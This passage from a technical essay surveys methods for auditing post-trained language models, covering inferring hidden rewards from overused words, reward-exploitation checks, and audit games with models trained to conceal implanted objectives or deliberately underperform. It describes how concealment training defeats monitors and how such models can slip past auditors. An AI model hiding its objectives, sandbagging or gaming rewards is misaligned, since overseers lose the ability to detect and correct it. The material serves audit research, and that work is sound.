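| DIBA, strongest model | 15.4% | 0.1% | 15 | 10 | 61% |

DIBA's flags look much more trustworthy, but DIBA misses at least 85% of the seen problems. Its false alarm rate is also uncertain, because Liu and colleagues used only 508 problems. If half were unseen, a single false alarm would be a rate of 0.4%, so a measured rate of 0.1% means there were no false alarms at that cutoff. With none among 254 problems, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, and then only about 11% of the strongest model's flags would be right.

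Average scores over many problems can give strong evidence that a model trained on a benchmark, even when each problem's score is only weak evidence about that problem. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, an AUC of 0.70 means that the average scores of seen and unseen problems differ by 0.74 standard deviations. With 100 independent problems in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/100) = 0.14 standard deviations, so the expected gap is more than five standard errors.

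Pooling more problems doesn't remove a difference in difficulty between the groups. If the suspect problems were easier by enough to shift their average score by 0.2 standard deviations, the false signal would grow from 1.4 standard errors with 100 problems in each group to 4.5 with 1,000. The benchmark's makers could prevent this by keeping a random half of the problems unpublished. Any consistent difference between the two halves would then have to come from what happened after publication.

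## Inferring what was rewarded from overused words and patterns

An examiner who knows which prompts a model trained on still doesn't know which features of the answers the grader rewarded. Overused words are a clue. OpenAI traced the overuse of "goblin" to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, but it could run that reward and read the scores. An outsider has to infer the reward from word frequencies, which is possible in principle if they also have the reference model.

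### Recovering scores from frequencies

At the optimum of training with a KL penalty, each output's new probability *t*(*y*) is its old probability *p*(*y*) multiplied by exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) and divided by *Z* (exponential tilting). Taking logarithms gives

log[*t*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)] = *r*(*y*)/*β* − log *Z*.

The log ratio of new to old probability is therefore the score divided by *β*, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Comparing two answers removes the constant. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the result as

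*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) = *β*{log[*t*(*a*)/*p*(*a*)] − log[*t*(*b*)/*p*(*b*)]}.

Suppose one answer's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.232 while another's falls from 0.4 to 0.341. Their log ratios are 0.84 and −0.16, a difference of 1.00. If *β* is 1, the grader gave the first answer one point more than the second. The second answer became rarer even though the grader may not have penalized it, because the probabilities have to sum to one.

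An examiner who doesn't know *β* can recover only the relative sizes of the score differences. The constant also differs between prompts, so the formula can't show whether the grader scored answers to one prompt higher than answers to another. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a more general form of this limit, in which behaviour determines a reward only up to a term that depends on the current state, which here is the text so far. For example, training with a grader that awards a point as soon as "river" appears would produce the same model as training with one that awards it at the end of any answer containing "river".

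The formula also assumes that training reached the optimum. With GRPO, the more common of two equally correct methods can rise from 60% to 90% of answers. The formula would then give a score difference of 1.8*β*, even though the true difference is zero. Lowering the temperature would also create false score differences.

### Without the starting frequencies

Suppose the examiner sees only the final frequencies in the four-answer example: 0.341, 0.256, 0.171 and 0.232. If the examiner assumes that all four answers started out equally likely, the formula gives the first answer a reward 0.39*β* higher than the last, even though the grader rewarded the last answer. The same frequencies could also occur without a grader if the model started with them.

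Any other objective could also explain the outputs, because for any set of scores *r*, a starting distribution *p*(*y*) proportional to *t*(*y*) exp(−*r*(*y*)/*β*) would have led to the same output distribution *t*. Collecting more outputs gives a more precise estimate of *t* but provides no information about *p*.

Human writing is a poor substitute for the missing reference model, because many models differ from it in the same ways. *Antislop* (2025) listed, for each of 67 models, the 120 words it overused most relative to human text, and "flickered" appeared on 98.5% of the lists. Overuse of a word that common doesn't distinguish a model with a hidden objective from the others.

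Even with samples from both models, nobody can count how often each whole answer occurs, because whole answers almost never repeat. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to estimate the scores. For each prompt, the network receives one answer from the trained model mixed with several from the reference model, and learns to score the trained model's answer highest. The partition constant *Z* cancels out of this comparison. The estimated scores correlated with those of the true reward at 0.89 or higher, and new models trained on them won close to half of their comparisons with the original trained models. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can explain the same model, so similar behaviour doesn't prove that they recovered the developer's reward.

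### How many outputs a phrase needs

Counting is still practical for short phrases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂, with a 5% false positive rate, an examiner needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

outputs from each model. For a phrase that goes from 1% to 2% of outputs, this is 7.84 × 0.0295/0.0001, or about 2,300.

| Change in the share of outputs with the phrase | Outputs needed from each model |
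|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 200 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 2%, when searching 10,000 phrases | 8,600 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 |

The third row applies a strict correction for testing many phrases, which an examiner needs when no particular phrase was under suspicion beforehand.

Detecting a change takes fewer outputs than measuring the reward behind it. With 2,300 outputs from each model, the phrase would appear about 23 times in one sample and 46 times in the other. The estimated score difference between outputs with and without the phrase would be 0.70*β*, but the 95% interval would be about 0.2*β* to 1.2*β*. Even a precise estimate might reflect hitchhiking, in which the grader rewarded something that tends to accompany the phrase.

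An examiner who can calculate the probabilities of whole outputs needs far fewer of them. Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, use a test that compares how likely each output is under a suspected model and under the reference model. The auditor multiplies these ratios together, output by output, and reports a change once the product reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the acceptable false positive rate. On average, any such test needs at least

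log(1/*α*)/*K*

outputs to detect a real change, where *K* is the KL divergence of the deployed model from the reference. In the four-answer example *K* is 0.073 nats, so the minimum at a 5% false positive rate is 41 outputs.

Each longer text can provide much more evidence. Harris and colleagues rewarded two small models for the number of characters in their continuations of "Once upon a time". The auditor knew the reference model and the reward, and trained a separate copy to stand in for the suspected model. On average, the test detected the change after 1.08 outputs from the Qwen model and after 4.4 to 6.6 from the Llama model, depending on a training setting. It raised false alarms in at most 6% of trials. This is fast, but the auditor already knew the objective. Someone with no guess would have to train a copy for every candidate objective.

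### Did human feedback cause "delve"?

The best-known overused words come from scientific writing. Words such as "delve" and "intricate" prompted Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, to search 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They found about 7,300 words that were significantly more common in 2024 than in 2020. From these they collected 50 whose rise had no obvious explanation, excluding words such as "omicron". ChatGPT-3.5 also overused 21 of the 50 when it wrote its own versions of abstracts from 2020.

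The words ChatGPT overuses in scientific abstracts, such as "delve", were much rarer in news text, Wikipedia and other scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's versions, so the original training text seemed unlikely to have caused the overuse. Juzek and Ward then gave human and ChatGPT abstracts to two versions of Llama 2. The version trained with fine-tuning and human feedback had a lower entropy per word on ChatGPT's abstracts (0.886) than on human ones (1.051), while the base version showed almost no difference (1.633 and 1.616). The result fits the idea that human feedback favoured the words, but ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in many other ways that could also explain it. A first experiment with human raters was inconclusive, partly because readers seemed to have become wary of "delve".

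Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, made a more direct comparison with a reference model. They cut 9,853 abstracts in half and had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves. Each version produced more than two million words.

| Word | Base version, uses per million words | Tuned version, uses per million words |
|---|---|---|
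| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The tuned version used 814 words significantly more than the base version did, and it used all but one of them significantly more than the human authors had. The size of each increase is less certain. The reported 8,343% rise for "nuanced" could easily have been half or twice as large, because the base version's rate of 0.6 per million is only about one use in its text. "Radar" also increased, but several of the abstracts were about radar and the tuned version kept to the topic where the base version did not, so this increase is not evidence of what raters liked.

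To test whether people prefer such words, the researchers generated 25,000 abstracts from summaries of 50 papers. They removed those with well-known AI words such as "realm", matched the rest for length, and chose 30 pairs in which one version contained many more of the favoured words. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire raters. After excluding nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more favoured words 52.4% of the time.

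Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each participant rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. The average preference in that model was 0.524, but they tested it against zero instead of 0.5, the value for no preference. Their *z* of 33.2 implies a standard error of about 0.016, so the average is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 13% of the time, so the experiment is suggestive at best.

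Even a preference this slight could have a large effect. In the usual model of paired comparisons, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a score difference of log(0.524/0.476), or 0.096. The optimum then multiplies the ratio between the two versions' probabilities by 2.6 if *β* is 0.1, and by about 120 if *β* is 0.02. This gain is for a whole abstract full of favoured words, so any single word would gain less.

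The two Llama versions also differ in more than human feedback, because the tuned version first learned from example answers. This matters because in Parikh's checkpoints, "serendipity" appeared after training on examples and became rarer after training on preferences. *Not X, but When* (2026) measured an overused Mandarin construction at separate training stages. Commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human text. Ten of 12 open checkpoints, which included base, example-trained and preference-trained versions, used it less than 0.5 times. Evidently neither kind of training always produces the habit, though the commercial models may have gone through a different version of either.

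*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines models' habit of correcting themselves for emphasis. It says human feedback is probably the main cause, but that its data can't settle the question because it compares tuned models only with people. Most claims about why models overuse a word have the same limitation.

### When the reward and an independent measure disagree

An examiner who knows the reward can also compare the model's score with an independent measure of the same quality. If the model has learned to exploit a flawed reward, its score should rise without a matching rise on the independent measure. In *SAGA*, Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues (2026) combined this comparison with measures of lost vocabulary. They trained models to write more grammatical Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian, using a parser (a program that analyses sentence structure) as the grader. The reward also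 included a bonus for varied vocabulary.

Their procedure flags a model if it fails any of three checks:

- The share of sentences that the reward parser accepts exceeds a quality score from a second parser, trained on other data, by more than 0.20.
- Lexical diversity, the average share of distinct words in a moving window of 20 words, falls by more than 0.10 from the base model.
- More than 15% of four-word sequences are repeats.

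The table shows the Danish results. A text counts as accepted if the parser finds at least one valid sentence in it. sDPO is a variant of preference training that weights pairs by score.

| Training | Lexical diversity | Gap | Accepted by reward parser | Accepted by second parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.899 | – | 80.0% | 86.5% |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 0.899 | 0.226 | 73.5% | 88.0% |
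| GRPO | 0.899 | 0.202 | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| sDPO | 0.902 | 0.175 | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| SAGA, fourth round | 0.913 | 0.072 | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The gap between the reward parser and the second parser flagged the DPO and GRPO models, although their lexical diversity had not changed, perhaps because the reward favored variety. Monitoring vocabulary alone would not have flagged them. But neither flag is convincing evidence of exploitation. DPO made the reward parser accept fewer texts and the second parser accept more, the opposite of what exploitation should do. GRPO's gap exceeded the limit by only 0.002. A clearer case was a Danish model trained on pass-or-fail verdicts, whose lexical diversity fell to 0.66 and whose gap reached 0.29.

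In Icelandic, the gap was already 0.465 before any training because the second parser had learned from texts of the 10th to 18th centuries. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues therefore flagged an Icelandic model if the reward parser accepted more of its texts than the base model's while the second parser accepted fewer. GRPO met this rule, but the second parser's acceptance rate fell by one percentage point on 400 prompts, which chance could easily explain. The second round of their own method also met the rule, but they did not flag it. In that round, acceptance rose from 70.4% to 85.4% on the reward parser and fell from 75.8% to 72.0% on the second parser, while lexical diversity rose.

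This check requires a known reward, so an examiner looking for a hidden objective could calculate the gap only for objectives that someone had already proposed.

### Audits of deliberately hidden objectives

In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective to test whether teams could find it. They taught the model 52 invented claims about what *reward models* (graders that are themselves trained models) prefer, then trained it to conceal them. Three of four teams uncovered the objective by searching the training data, writing prompts designed to elicit the objective, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into recognizable features. None of these methods uses a loss of diversity as evidence.

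Word frequencies proved more useful in a later attempt on a copy of that model. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran the trained model and its reference over the same ordinary web text, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 documents. At each position, they recorded the 100 next tokens whose *logits*, the numbers a network converts into probabilities, had risen most from the reference to the trained model. They then ranked tokens by how often each appeared on these lists. A difference in logits equals the log ratio of the probabilities plus a constant, so the method applies the formula for recovering scores to one token at a time.

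The ranking contained tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims, even though the web text was unrelated to them.

| Token | Implanted claim about reward models |
|---|---|
| chocolate | They prefer recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong |
| Kotlin | They penalize a feature called nullable types in Kotlin, a programming language |
| math | They prefer answers that reassure the user that math can be difficult |

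The token "chocolate" is almost enough to identify the claim. "Kotlin" shows the subject but not that the model should avoid something, and few people would guess the third claim from "math". Kocher and colleagues also matched the tokens to a list of claims they already had, but an auditor without the list would have to decide which tokens mattered. The choice of text also matters. Tokens for colours, which point to a claim about answers in Spanish, emerged only from Spanish or multilingual text.

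In tests on the 56 models built by Sheshadri and colleagues, the results depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model. With their best tool, which collects continuations of varied raw texts, an AI agent found the right behaviour in 86.6% of runs on models that were trained on documents describing the behaviour and received the weaker training against confessing. On models trained on demonstrations, the tool helped much less, and its advantage mostly disappeared after the stronger training. The agent could also submit ten guesses per run, so even a successful run could include nine wrong answers for someone to rule out. Some tools found relevant evidence that the agent ignored or couldn't separate from noise, which is likely to be a problem with any long list of overused words too.

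Training a model against a monitor can remove the signs the monitor detects but not the behaviour itself, as Sheshadri and colleagues found with models trained not to confess.

In another game, which Kocher and colleagues describe, auditors had to find which of five models were deliberately underperforming. Two were, and the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. Results on implanted behaviours may also be a poor guide to behaviours that arise by accident. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours will also help with accidental ones.

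### Why a legitimate objective can leave the same trace

Even a perfect reconstruction of the scores used in training doesn't show why answers received them. Harris and colleagues describe a company that hosts a model, charges by the token and secretly trains the model to write longer answers. Another company might train the same model on ratings from people who like thorough answers. If both companies give the same scores to the same answers, they produce the same model, and no test of the outputs can distinguish them. The test that needed only a few outputs would probably flag both companies, because it checks only whether the outputs fit a length-trained model better than the reference.

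Judging whether a model has exploited a feature of its reward requires information from outside the outputs. To find exploited features in a reconstructed reward, Beigi and colleagues start from examples that someone has already identified as bad. They flag a feature if it adds much more to the score on those examples than it usually does. Without such examples, a feature that rewards length would look like any other.

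Testing a disclosed grader on ordinary outputs can also miss the difference. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses an AI judge that agrees with human experts except on a few rare outputs, which it overrates. Suppose these make up 0.1% of the reference model's outputs. A random sample of 100 outputs would contain none of them about 90% of the time. If the judge's error multiplies their weight relative to other outputs by 1,000, they make up about half of the trained model's outputs.

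Two objectives can be told apart on prompts where they would score the same answer differently. If a user asks for a one-sentence reply, a rater who values thoroughness should still accept one sentence, while a grader that counts tokens would score a page higher.
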